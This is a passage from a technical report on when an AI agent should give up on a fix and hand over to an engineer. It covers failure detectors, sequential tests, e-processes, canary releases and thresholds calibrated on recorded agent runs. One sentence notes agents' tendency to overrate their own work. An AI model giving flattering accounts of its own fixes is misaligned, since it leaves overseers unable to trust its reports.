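The break-even rule costs 22% more than the best timeout, which is far better than its guarantee of at most twice the ideal cost might suggest. Most of the extra cost comes from the 30% of fixes that fail, where the agent waits almost 18 minutes longer than it needs to.

### Failure detectors

Programs that run across many computers have long had to decide whether a silent machine has crashed or is just slow. Usually, each machine sends a regular message, called a heartbeat, and a monitor, called a *failure detector*, reports a suspected crash if no heartbeat arrives before a timeout. A shorter timeout detects crashes sooner but raises more false alarms, and the same tradeoff applies to a timeout on an agent's fix. Dobre, Pop and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems*, add that a timeout that is long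 for one system can be very short for another, and that a fixed timeout cannot adapt when conditions change.

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, proposed three measures that are now standard in the field. *Detection time* is the time from the crash until the detector permanently suspects the machine. It corresponds to the detection delay of a rule for abandoning fixes. *Mistake recurrence time* is the time from one false suspicion to the next. *Mistake duration* is the time the detector takes to correct a false suspicion.

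A single accuracy figure would hide how often a detector makes mistakes and how long they last. In an example from the paper, one detector repeatedly marks a healthy machine as trusted for 12 units of time and then as suspect for 4, while another does so for 3 and then 1. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. If each mistake wakes an engineer, the second is much worse. Mistake duration matters when the agent can withdraw an alert before anyone has acted on it, but matters little once an engineer has taken over.

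Chen and colleagues also found two flaws in the common timeout, which starts a new countdown whenever a heartbeat arrives. If one heartbeat arrives quickly, the countdown for the next starts early and is more likely to expire too soon. And if the last heartbeat before a crash is badly delayed, detection is delayed by the same amount. They fix both flaws by counting from the time the machine was due to send each heartbeat. If the machine sends a heartbeat every η seconds and the monitor allows δ seconds after each sending time, the detection time cannot exceed δ + η, however slow the network is. Among detectors with the same heartbeat rate and limit on detection time, this one is the most likely to correctly report a healthy machine as healthy at a random moment.

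In their worked example, the detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delivers the rest in 0.02 seconds on average. Sending a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds, with an allowance of 20.03 seconds, meets these requirements. A mistake then requires three heartbeats in a row to be lost or late, which happens a few times in a million checks, and a month contains about 260,000.

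An agent can make a similar error with its own deadline. If it restarts a ten-minute countdown at every retry or good probe, the countdown may never run out. Starting the countdown only once, at the first fix, avoids this.

These measures assume that a crashed machine stays down, but an agent's fix often restores the service temporarily. *Quality of Service of an Asynchronous Crash-Recovery Leader Election Algorithm* (Reis and Vieira, 2017) describes further measures from earlier work on machines that crash and return, including the share of crashes that the detector detects. A timeout can miss a service that fails repeatedly but briefly, because each crash can end before the timeout expires.

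### A benchmark on real networks

Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, compared 13 failure detectors on four computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. The computers sent 10 or 100 heartbeats per second, and the researchers recorded each configuration for 24 hours. They replayed the recordings to ten of the detectors and ran the other three live, because those send their own probes or exchange information. To measure detection time, they simulated a crash about every 30 seconds by suppressing a computer's messages.

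The table shows results for the ten replayed detectors, with simulated crashes and moderate load on the machines. Each entry is the average time between mistakes for the best detector and setting that met the limit on detection time.

| Limit on detection time | 100 heartbeats per second | 10 heartbeats per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 16 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 100 ms | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
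| 200 ms | 21 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 500 ms | 2.3 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| 2,000 ms | 34 minutes | 79 minutes |

At 100 heartbeats per second, allowing 40 times as long for detection made mistakes about 130 times rarer. Increasing the detection time from 100 to 200 milliseconds barely helped, but increasing it further helped a lot. More frequent heartbeats helped only when the detector had to be very fast, so an agent that can wait several minutes may gain little from probing every second instead of every ten seconds.

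No detector was best everywhere, and a simple rule can evidently be good enough when the time limit is long. With a limit of 500 milliseconds, a detector called 2W, which combines a short and a long record of recent arrivals, came first in 12 of 16 comparisons. With a limit of two seconds, 2W and the oldest method in the benchmark each had the lowest mistake rate in four of the eight scenarios. The oldest method is a version of Chen, Toueg and Aguilera's detector that predicts the next arrival and adds a constant margin.

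In one recording, heartbeats normally arrived about 10 milliseconds apart and 99.9% of the gaps were under 68 milliseconds, but one gap lasted 219.7 seconds. For most of that time, the detectors wrongly suspected that the machine had crashed. This counted as a single mistake, so it barely changed the mistake rate, but the best detectors were wrong for more than three times the share of time that they were in the recordings with higher load. An agent's operators could examine thousands of ordinary recoveries and still have no warning of such a long delay. Wang and colleagues studied crashes and delays of milliseconds, so their figures do not apply to web-service repairs, but rare long delays are likely to be a problem there too.

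### The running case with a fixed window

In the running case, one good probe does not confirm recovery. Suppose the agent treats three successful probes in a row as recovery and otherwise gives up after 12 minutes. Within 12 probes, 58% of failed fixes will produce three successes in a row, so the agent will miss those failures. If the agent requires seven in a row instead, it will miss only 2.7% of failed fixes but abandon 28% of working ones. The 12.3-minute timeout depends on the assumption that a failed fix never looks like a recovery, which is false here.

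A better rule for noisy probes is to count the failures in a fixed window. The agent collects 18 probes and abandons the fix if at least 6 of them fail. A working fix averages 1.8 failures in 18 probes and a failed fix averages 9, so the threshold lies between the two. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, which gives both error rates:

False alarm: P(at least 6 failures in 18 | each fails with probability 0.1) = 0.6%

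Missed failure: P(at most 5 failures in 18 | each fails with probability 0.5) = 4.8%

At least 18 probes are needed to keep false alarms below 1% and missed failures below 5%. Moving the threshold by one in either direction lowers one error rate and raises the other.

| Abandon if at least | False alarm | Missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 18 fail | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 6 of 18 fail | 0.6% | 4.8% |
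| 7 of 18 fail | 0.1% | 11.9% |

The agent can hand over as soon as six probes have failed, because later probes cannot change the verdict. This cuts the average time to a decision on a failed fix from 18 minutes to about 12 without affecting either error rate. Similarly, the agent can accept the fix after 13 successes, which takes 14.4 minutes on average for a working fix.

These error rates depend on the assumed figures. If the service fails only 30% of its probes after a failed fix, the rule will miss the failure 53% of the time. The 0.6% false alarm rate applies only to a single window. If the agent moves the window forward every minute and tests again, false alarms accumulate, as they do with repeated p-values.

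### Failures in a row

Many monitoring systems use an even simpler rule, which is to act after k consecutive failures. The formula for its average waiting time, used earlier for alerts, follows from a short argument. Let m(k) be the average number of probes until the first run of k failures, when each probe fails with probability p. To get k in a row, the agent must first see k − 1 in a row and then one more probe. With probability p this one fails too and the run is complete. Otherwise the count starts again from zero. Hence

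m(k) = m(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p)m(k), or m(k) = (m(k − 1) + 1)/p.

Starting from m(0) = 0, this gives

m(k) = (1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)pᵏ).

For the running case, with one probe a minute, the averages are as follows.

| Failures in a row | Probes to a false alarm (working fix) | Probes to detection (failed fix) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,110 (18.5 hours) | 14 |
| 4 | 11,110 (7.7 days) | 30 |

Requiring one more consecutive failure makes false alarms about ten times rarer and roughly doubles the detection delay. A rule of three failures in a row detects a failed fix after 14 minutes on average, which looks competitive with the fixed window, but the delay varies widely. Within the first 18 probes, the rule misses 25% of failed fixes and raises a false alarm on 1.4% of working ones, both worse than the window's rates, because every success resets the count. If two failures and one success keep repeating,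 12 of 18 probes fail and the rule of three never acts, whereas the window rule would abandon the fix at the eighth probe.

Counting consecutive failures works much better when a failed service fails every probe, as a crashed machine does. The rule of three then triggers after three minutes and the window after six. This also explains why three missing heartbeats in a row work so well in Chen, Toueg and Aguilera's example, where a crashed machine sends nothing and a healthy one rarely loses a message.

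The rule of three produces more false alarms when failures cluster. Suppose a healthy service still fails 10% of its probes overall, but after one failure the next probe fails with probability 0.5, perhaps because network trouble lasts longer than a minute. The average time to a false alarm then drops from 1,110 probes to 78. Clustering also increases false alarms under the window rule. Operators can check for clustering by counting how often one failure follows another in the records of a healthy service.

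An agent can also combine the two rules and abandon the fix after three consecutive failures or six failures in 18 probes, whichever comes first. If the probes are independent, it will abandon at most 2.1% of working fixes within the 18 minutes and miss at most 4.8% of failed ones. If the service is completely down, it will abandon the fix after three minutes.

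## Sequential tests of whether the fix works

The fixed window in the running case is set at 18 probes, even when the first few leave little doubt. A sequential test can stop sooner. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the standard method, the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT).

### The likelihood ratio

The SPRT measures evidence by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the data are if the fix failed than if it worked. In the running case, a probe fails with probability 0.5 after a failed fix and 0.1 after a working one, so each failed probe multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each successful probe multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. The ratio starts at 1, and after n independent probes it is

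Λₙ = 5^(failed probes) × 0.556^(successful probes).

In the report's opening example, seven probes succeeded and three failed, so the ratio is 5³ × 0.556⁷, or about 2. These results are about twice as probable after a failed restart as after a successful one, which is very weak evidence that the restart failed.

Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios. On the log scale, a failed probe adds 1.609 to the score and a successful one subtracts 0.588. One failure offsets about 2.7 successes because failures are rare when the service is healthy. The table shows the score over six probes.

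| Minute | Probe | Log score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | 1.61 | 5.0 |
| 2 | succeeds | 1.02 | 2.8 |
| 3 | fails | 2.63 | 13.9 |
| 4 | succeeds | 2.04 | 7.7 |
| 5 | fails | 3.65 | 38.6 |
| 6 | fails | 5.26 | 192.9 |

The same arithmetic works for any reading whose probabilities after failure and success are known, including scores learned from recorded agent runs.

### The two boundaries

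The agent abandons the fix when the ratio rises to an upper boundary B and accepts the fix when the ratio falls to a lower boundary A. In between, it waits for another probe. The boundaries depend on the probabilities of a false alarm (α) and a missed failure (β) that the operators will tolerate.

*The sequential probability ratio test (2003)*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a short proof of how they are related. Take every sequence of probes that ends with the agent abandoning the fix. Each is at least B times as probable after a failed fix as after a working one, because the ratio has reached B. Adding up all these sequences gives

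P(abandon | failed) ≥ B × P(abandon | worked), or 1 − β ≥ Bα.

The same argument for the lower boundary gives β ≤ A(1 − α). Wald's approximation treats both as equalities:

B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α).

The 18-probe window is based on the limits α = 0.01 and β = 0.05. These limits give B = 95 and A = 0.0505, so the boundaries on the log scale are 4.55 and −2.99. In the table above, the agent abandons the fix at minute 6.

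An engineer can also write the rule as counts. The agent abandons the fix after three failures if no probe has succeeded, after four failures if at most three probes have succeeded, and after five failures if at most five have. It accepts the fix after six successes with no failures, or after eight successes with one failure.

The equalities would be exact only if the ratio always landed on a boundary. In practice it jumps past, which statisticians call *overshoot*. For example, a third failure in a row takes the ratio from 25 to 125, past the boundary at 95. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's thresholds therefore guarantee only that the two error rates sum to at most α + β, that the false alarm rate stays below α/(1 − β), and that the missed failure rate stays below β/(1 − α). The false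 alarm rate can still exceed α, or the missed failure rate β.

For the running case those limits are 1.05% and 5.05%, barely above the 1% and 5% targets. Operators who want a strict guarantee can use 1/α = 100 and β = 0.05 as the boundaries instead. With one probe at a time, the switch changes none of the agent's decisions in the first 34 minutes.

Overshoot makes the test more cautious here. Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% and a missed-failure rate of about 3.5%, both below the targets. Fischer and Ramdas use some of this unused allowance by inflating each step of the ratio as far as the false-alarm guarantee permits. In their simulations of a one-sided test with normally distributed data, this saved 3.4% to 11.8% of the observations. They found a smaller gain for yes-or-no data, so an agent that reads simple probes can probably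 do without the adjustment.

### How many probes the test needs

After a failed fix, the score rises on average by 0.5 × 1.609 − 0.5 × 0.588 = 0.511 per probe. After a working fix, it falls on average by 0.368 per probe. By Wald's identity, the average final score equals the average number of probes times the average change per probe, so the expected number of probes is the average final score divided by the average change.

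If the fix failed, the score ends near 4.55 with probability 0.95 and near −2.99 with probability 0.05, so it averages 4.18. Dividing by 0.511, the average increase per probe, gives an expected 8.2 probes. The same calculation for a working fix gives 7.9. These figures ignore overshoot, which adds one or two probes.

The next table includes overshoot and compares the test with the early-stopping version of the fixed window.

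| Rule | False alarm | Missed failure | Average probes, failed fix | Average probes, working fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 failures in 18 probes | 0.6% | 4.8% | 12 | 14.4 |
| SPRT | 0.6% | 3.5% | 9.7 | 9.0 |

The SPRT is faster and misses fewer failures than the window, but it has no time limit. The window has always finished by 18 probes, while the SPRT is still undecided at that point on about 7% of failed fixes and 5% of working ones. Operators can add a limit, but if the agent hands over every case still open after 30 probes, the false-alarm rate rises to about 1.3%.

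### What the optimality theorem covers

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no test with false-alarm and missed-failure rates as low as the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, whether the fix failed or worked. The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong, because one might expect a test to save time on failed fixes by taking longer on working ones.

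The theorem applies only to independent observations and two fully specified possibilities, here failure probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, so it does not cover a service that fails 30% of its probes. The score for such a service rises by an average of only 0.07 per probe, so the SPRT takes about 18 probes on average, twice as many as in the cases it was built for.

The theorem also covers only the average length of the test, so another test may well finish sooner in a particular incident or have a shorter worst case. It doesn't show how to choose the error rates α and β, and if they are badly chosen, the agent will make the wrong tradeoff between the two errors even though the test is as short as possible on average.

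### E-processes

The SPRT's error rates depend on the agent following the test until it reaches a boundary. During an incident, an engineer may check the result early, or the agent may run out of budget. An *e-process* measures the evidence against a hypothesis as data arrive, and it remains valid no matter when or why the agent stops.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* explains e-processes through betting. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the fix works. If the fix does work, the odds are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds one dollar. Large wealth is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

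If the fix works, the likelihood ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler making fair bets. The next probe multiplies the ratio by 5 with probability 0.1 and by 0.556 with probability 0.9, so the average multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

*Ville's inequality* limits how often such a gambler can get rich by luck:

P(the evidence ever reaches 1/α | the fix works) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 100 dollars. Stopping doesn't make the bets less fair or more favorable, so expected wealth is still at most one dollar. If the gambler reaches 100 dollars with probability P, expected wealth is at least 100P, so P can't exceed 0.01.

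The agent abandons the fix when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 100 in the running case. It can check after every probe indefinitely, and the probability of a false alarm over the whole period stays at or below 1%. If the fix has failed, each probe adds an average of 0.511 to the natural log of the ratio, which must reach 4.61, the log of 100. The rule therefore takes about 9 probes on average, or about 10 with overshoot.

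Unlike the SPRT, this rule has no threshold for accepting that the fix works. If the assumed probabilities are right, it will eventually flag every failed fix, but monitoring would continue forever for most working fixes. The operators therefore need a separate rule for when to stop monitoring, such as a time limit or the SPRT's lower boundary.

An engineer can also interpret evidence that is still below the threshold. If it has reached 40, a working fix would have had at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever producing evidence that high. The engineer can then run more probes and continue the same calculation.

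An agent that reads several signals, such as health probes and response times, can keep an e-process for each and average them. The average is also an e-process, even if the signals depend on each other, as long as the agent fixes the weights before seeing the data. Multiplying the e-processes would count the same evidence twice if two signals had reacted to the same cause.

### When the assumed probabilities are wrong

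The guarantees depend on the assumed failure rates of 0.1 and 0.5. If the healthy service actually fails 20% of its probes, the SPRT will abandon about one working fix in eight, instead of one in 180. If the service fails only 30% of its probes after a failed fix, the SPRT will miss the failure about 46% of the time. The fixed window does slightly worse.

The agent should never assign zero probability to a probe result. If it assumes that a broken service fails every probe, one lucky success multiplies the ratio by zero. This erases all earlier evidence of failure, and no later failure can raise the ratio again.

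Clustered failures are at least as serious. In the earlier example, where a healthy service fails half of the probes that follow a failure, the SPRT's false-alarm rate rises from 0.6% to about 7%. The test abandons the fix if the first three probes fail, and the probability of that rises from 0.1% to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

The agent can correct for clustering if it knows the pattern. An e-process requires only that each bet be fair given what has already happened, so the observations need not be independent. After a failed probe, the next one fails half the time whether or not the fix worked, so it provides no evidence and its multiplier is 1. Three failures at the start then give a ratio of 5 instead of 125. With this correction, the agent needs about 12 probes instead of 9 to detect a failed fix, ignoring overshoot, but the 1% limit on false alarms holds again.

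### Unknown failure rates

Statisticians call a hypothesis *composite* if it allows more than one value, such as any failure rate of 0.3 or more. The SPRT extends easily to this case. Fischer and Ramdas prove that, for their version of the test and data like these probes, the false-alarm guarantee covers every failure rate at or below the assumed healthy rate. The missed-failure guarantee covers every rate at or above the assumed broken rate, and neither guarantee covers the rates in between.

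This suggests setting the broken rate to the lowest value that would justify waking an engineer rather than the most likely one. If the agent uses 0.3 instead of 0.5, an e-process with a threshold of 100 detects a true rate of 0.3 in about 30 probes instead of 65, ignoring overshoot. If the true rate is 0.5, it needs about 11 probes instead of 9. The main drawback is that the SPRT would take about 25 probes instead of 8 to accept a working fix.

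The agent can also learn the broken rate as it goes. Before each probe, it estimates the rate from earlier probes only and uses that estimate in place of 0.5. Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, average over all possible rates. With equal weight on every rate, this is the same as using the estimate

(failed probes so far + 1) / (all probes so far + 2).

Three failures at the start then multiply the evidence by 5, 6.7 and 7.5, or 250 in total. But the estimated failure rate needs a floor at the healthy rate of 0.1. Without one, the estimate for a service that never fails would drop towards zero, and the agent would collect evidence against the fix because the service was healthier than expected. Fischer and Ramdas include such a floor in their version.

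Learning the broken rate does not help if the healthy rate changes, for example because traffic rises during the incident. Lindon and Malek solve this with a comparison, which they illustrate with Wald's example of two guns firing at a target in gusty wind. The chance of a hit changes from shot to shot, but the wind affects both guns equally, so a test can compare their hits without knowing that chance.

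An agent can do the same by restarting a randomly chosen half of its servers. If the restart made no difference and both groups receive equal traffic, the next error is equally likely to come from either group, whatever the overall error rate. The agent can then test whether errors arrive from the two groups like tosses of a fair coin. The test remains valid if something else changes both groups' error rates in proportion, but not if a separate problem affects only one group.

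### The burden of proof

The *null hypothesis* is the one that stands until the evidence contradicts it. The e-process rule above uses "the fix works" as the null, so the agent needs evidence that the fix failed before abandoning it. An agent can instead use "the fix failed" as the null and continue only if it has evidence that the fix works.

For that version, the agent inverts the likelihood ratio. Each successful probe multiplies the inverse by 1.8, and each failed probe divides it by 5. If the agent accepts the fix only when the inverse reaches 1/β = 20, it will accept at most 5% of failed fixes. Accepting a working fix takes about 8 probes on average, ignoring overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas use the same inversion to set the SPRT's lower boundary.

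The SPRT requires evidence to accept either hypothesis, so it makes no difference which one the operators call the null, as long as α and β stay attached to the same errors. The choice does matter if time runs out before the test reaches a boundary. With three failures in ten probes, the likelihood ratio of 2 is far from either boundary. If time runs out then, the agent keeps the fix if its null is "the fix works" and wakes the engineer if its null is "the fix failed". When probes are infrequent or noisy, many incidents will end this way, and the outcome will depend on the choice of null more often than on the evidence.

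Presuming that a fix works is defensible when it has a good record, can do little harm, and leaves the service usable in the meantime. For example, if the fix is to restart one of twenty identical web servers at night, there is little point in calling an engineer about a server that will probably recover.

Presuming failure is easier to justify when the fix is new or could cause damage that grows with time, such as a switch to a backup database that may be losing writes. It also counteracts agents' tendency to overrate their own work. However, the agent will treat a fix that works slowly as a failure until there is enough evidence that it works, so it may interrupt an engineer unnecessarily.

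The agent's past success rate matters even with the SPRT. If fixes work 78.5% of the time, the highest repair rate in SREGym, about 1% of the fixes the test accepts will have failed. At the lowest rate, 40.4%, about 5% will have failed. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the second agent produces many more failed fixes, so more of them pass the test.

In a clinical trial, the null hypothesis is that the treatment has no benefit, and the trial must produce evidence against it. Many trials also have a *futility* rule, which stops the trial early if it is unlikely to succeed. In *Clinical trials with interim analyses*, Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical trial planned for 385 events, such as deaths or relapses. The hazard ratio is the rate of events with the treatment divided by the rate without it, so values below 1 favour the treatment. The monitoring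 committee should recommend stopping if the ratio is at least 1 after 129 events, or at least 0.9 after 257.

If the treatment's true hazard ratio is 0.75, the trial would detect the benefit 80% of the time without the futility rule and 78% with it. The rule therefore lowers power by two percentage points but ends many hopeless trials early. An agent makes the same tradeoff when it abandons a fix that is unlikely to recover. However, a futility rule can perform very badly if the benefit appears late.

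Asikanius and colleagues stress that stopping a trial for futility does not show whether the treatment works. It means only that the trial was unlikely to show a benefit. Similarly, an agent that presumes its fix has failed and runs out of time should report that it could not confirm the fix worked, not that the fix failed.

Trial designers also distinguish binding from non-binding futility rules. Under a binding rule, a trial must stop when it meets the futility criterion. This leaves fewer chances for a false positive, so the designers can relax the threshold for success slightly, but the error guarantee no longer holds if the committee overrides the rule. Most trials use a non-binding rule, which leaves the threshold unchanged and lets the committee decide whether to stop.

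The SPRT's upper boundary is 95 instead of 100 because some working fixes reach the lower boundary first, and the agent then stops testing them. If the agent might continue the same test after accepting a fix, it should use 100. Even then, the test is badly suited to catching a later relapse, which calls for change-point detection.

### Netflix's canary tests

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix has used sequential tests to decide whether to stop a software release. In a *canary test*, a small random group of users receives the new version and a control group keeps the old one. The null hypothesis is that the new version is no worse, or for some measurements no different, so stopping the release requires evidence. This is a reasonable presumption for a change that affects few users and is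 easy to withdraw.

The test compares whole distributions instead of averages. One of the main measurements is play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of the video. A new version could leave the average unchanged but lengthen the longest delays, which would mostly affect users with slow connections. The test is *nonparametric*, so it does not assume a particular shape for the distribution of delays.

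For each version, the system calculates a band that should contain the true distribution throughout the test. The bands narrow as data arrive. The system rejects the new version once the bands separate in the harmful direction. It accepts the new version once the bands indicate that any harmful difference is smaller than a tolerance the developers chose. The acceptance rule ensures that the test ends and lets developers calculate the maximum number of observations in advance.

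Lindon and colleagues report two cases, both with a false-detection limit of 1%. In one, a change to the application increased play delay. The test detected this after about 65 seconds, and the new version did not reach general release. By 100 seconds, the data showed that the 75th percentile of the delay had risen by between 51 and 635 milliseconds. In the other, a bug prevented videos from starting on several types of device. The test compared the times between successful starts and detected the problem in 11.08 seconds. The company's earlier tests, which allowed only one analysis of the data at a fixed time, would have taken 30 minutes or more.

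Developers at Netflix had been running those earlier tests repeatedly to get faster answers. To measure how this affected false alarms, Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons of two identical versions and tested each after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, two standard tests, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Mann-Whitney, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, respectively. The sequential test raised none. Its 5% limit covers an unlimited number of looks, so the chance of a false alarm in any finite number of looks is below 5%.

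The speed in the two cases depends on Netflix's traffic. If an agent applied the same bands to the running case, with failure rates of 0.5 and 0.1 in two groups of servers, it would typically need about 217 probes per group. At one probe per minute, this would take over three and a half hours, compared with about 9 minutes for the e-process. Some of the difference comes from measuring a control group, and the rest from the bands' weaker assumptions about the data. An agent on a busy service could avoid most of the wait by testing real user requests instead of probes.

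The test's guarantee is also weaker when data arrive slowly. A test that compares the times between events relies on the distribution of those times staying the same throughout. Lindon and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a test that lasts seconds, but not for one on a rarely used device, where usage patterns may change before the test ends. They suggest comparing each version's share of the events instead, using the method that Lindon and Malek developed.

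## Stopping rules calibrated on recorded agent runs

The SPRT and the e-process both require the probability of each reading after a working fix and after a failed one. Operators can estimate these probabilities for a health probe that either succeeds or fails. Estimating them is much harder for a verifier's score, which can take many values and usually depends on everything the agent has done so far. But if operators have records of past runs and know which ones succeeded, they can set a threshold directly from those records.

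### One maximum per run

Suppose a verifier scores the run after every step, with higher scores indicating a greater risk of failure, and the agent gives up as soon as a score exceeds a threshold. A successful run then causes a false alarm only if its highest score is above the threshold. Operators therefore need only the highest score from each successful run. To limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, they set the threshold so that about 95% of these scores do not exceed it.

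A ranking argument makes this exact. Take N recorded successful runs and one new successful run from the same source. The new run's maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1, so it exceeds the k-th smallest recorded maximum with probability at most 1 − k/(N + 1). For a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the recorded maximum with rank

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 runs and a limit of 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest recorded score. With fewer than 19 runs, no recorded score is high enough to guarantee the limit. This method is a form of *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that derive guarantees from the ranks of past scores without assuming a particular distribution.

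The argument works even if the scores within a run depend on each other. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two-armed robots, whose successive readings are closely related. The method takes one maximum per run, so only the runs as wholes must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely. In the running case, the operators could record the highest log score that each past working fix reached. If failures cluster, these maxima and the threshold will be higher, so the operators don't have to model the clustering.

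Calibrating the limit separately for each minute makes the agent abandon more working fixes than intended. Suppose the operators count failed probes and set each minute's limit so that at most 5% of working fixes reach it at that minute. The agent then abandons a fix after two failures in the first three probes, three in the first eight, four in the first 14 or five in the first 18. At any given minute, no more than 4.4% of working fixes are at or above the limit. But 8.2% reach it at some point in the 18 minutes, and that share keeps growing if the agent continues.

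The share of successful runs that survive every check can't be calculated from each check's rate alone, because it depends on whether the checks stop the same runs. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue. If both checks stop the same runs, 98% survive, but if they stop different ones, 96% do. With six such checks, the figure could be anywhere from 88% to 98%.

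### E-valuator

A threshold set from run maxima is valid for any score, even a useless one, but the number of failures the rule catches depends on the score. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) replaces the verifier's latest score with an estimated likelihood ratio for all its scores so far. The rule can then treat a run whose estimated chance of success has just dropped from 0.9 to 0.5 differently from one that has stayed at 0.5 throughout.

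A classifier supplies the estimate. For each step, the researchers train a logistic regression on recorded runs to predict g, the probability of success given the scores up to that step. If a share π of all runs succeed, Bayes' rule gives

likelihood ratio = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

For example, if 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 4 × 1.5 = 6. The second factor corrects for the overall success rate, so the classifier's estimate counts as evidence of failure only if it is below that rate.

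This ratio is an estimate, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from its maximum in each recorded run, using runs that the classifier was not trained on. If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and a threshold of 1/α would limit false alarms without further data.

They also allow for an unlucky set of records. The ranking argument limits false alarms on average over all the sets of runs that the operators might have recorded, but a particular set can give a threshold that is too low. With 19 runs and a 5% limit, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. The researchers therefore take the smallest rank k for which

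P(at least k successes in n trials, each with probability 1 − α) ≤ δ,

where n is the number of successful runs. The threshold is too low only if at least k of the n maxima fall below the true cutoff, and each does so with probability at most 1 − α. The false-alarm rate therefore stays within α unless the recorded runs were unlucky, which has probability at most δ.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions. Two of their three agents called tools, and the third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which estimated the probability of success after each tool call, or a model trained to grade steps of reasoning. In the main tests, they calibrated each rule on 20% of the runs and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits. The table gives results for HotpotQA, a set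 of general-knowledge questions, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

| Rule | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the verifier's probability of success falls below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from e-process theory | 84% | 41% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from run maxima (E-valuator) | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's score, threshold from run maxima | 36% | 12% |

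Only the two rules based on run maxima stay within the limit. E-valuator detects more than twice as many failures as the other one, although part of that difference comes from its higher false-alarm rate.

The researchers also tried correcting the verifier's probabilities so that, for instance, 30% of runs with a score of 0.3 succeed. This does not limit false alarms either. In their extreme example, 198,000 of 200,000 runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 2,000 have a 50% chance. About 990 runs in the first group and 1,000 in the second will succeed if allowed to finish. A rule that abandons every run with less than a 1% chance stops the whole first group, including about half of all the runs that would have succeeded.

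E-valuator also stops failed runs earlier. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it took an average of 5.5 steps to do so with a limit of 30%, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. In another comparison on MATH, stopping runs early with E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the tokens, while rules based on the verifier's score alone needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. Losing about one correct answer in seven to save about a sixth of the tokens is still a poor trade unless tokens are expensive or correct answers have little value.

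False-alarm limits of 30% and 40% are also far too loose for a rule that wakes engineers. If 70% of an agent's fixes work and its rule performs as E-valuator did on HotpotQA, 48% of its handovers will be unnecessary. A stricter limit would reduce that share, but the rule would detect fewer failures. The verifiers in these tests were weak. Their probability of rating a random successful run above a random failed one was between 0.59 and 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. Calibration can limit a weak verifier's false alarms, but it can't make the verifier better at telling successful runs from failed ones.

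### Gates on internal activations

Ruan and colleagues predict failure from the agent's activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it produces text. They use *linear probes*, simple classifiers unrelated to the health probes in the running case. After each of the first six rounds of a run, a gate stops the run if the predicted risk is above that gate's threshold. They call this series of gates a cascade and express its false-alarm limit as *recall*, the share of would-be successful runs that pass all the gates. At 90% recall, the cascade wrongly stops 10% of those runs.

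The gates need different thresholds because an early gate can save the most computation but has the least evidence. Ruan and colleagues considered six survival requirements for each gate, from keeping 85% of successful runs to keeping 100%, which turns the gate off, for a total of 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. For each combination, they set the thresholds on one group of runs and simulated the whole cascade on a second group. They chose the combination that saved the most tokens while exceeding the target recall by at least two percentage points, and tested it on a third group.

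The two-point margin is necessary because the best of 46,656 combinations will perform well partly by luck. In a check on 20 random splits of the data, up to 12 of the cascades chosen without the margin fell below the target on new runs, compared with at most four of those chosen with it. A formal guarantee requires one more group of runs not used in the search.

The main experiment used TextCraft, a text game about making items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each pairing of model and environment had 800 runs. The table gives the share of all generated tokens saved by each method, including a version with only one gate.

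| Environment and model | One gate, 90% recall | Six gates, 90% recall | Six gates, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
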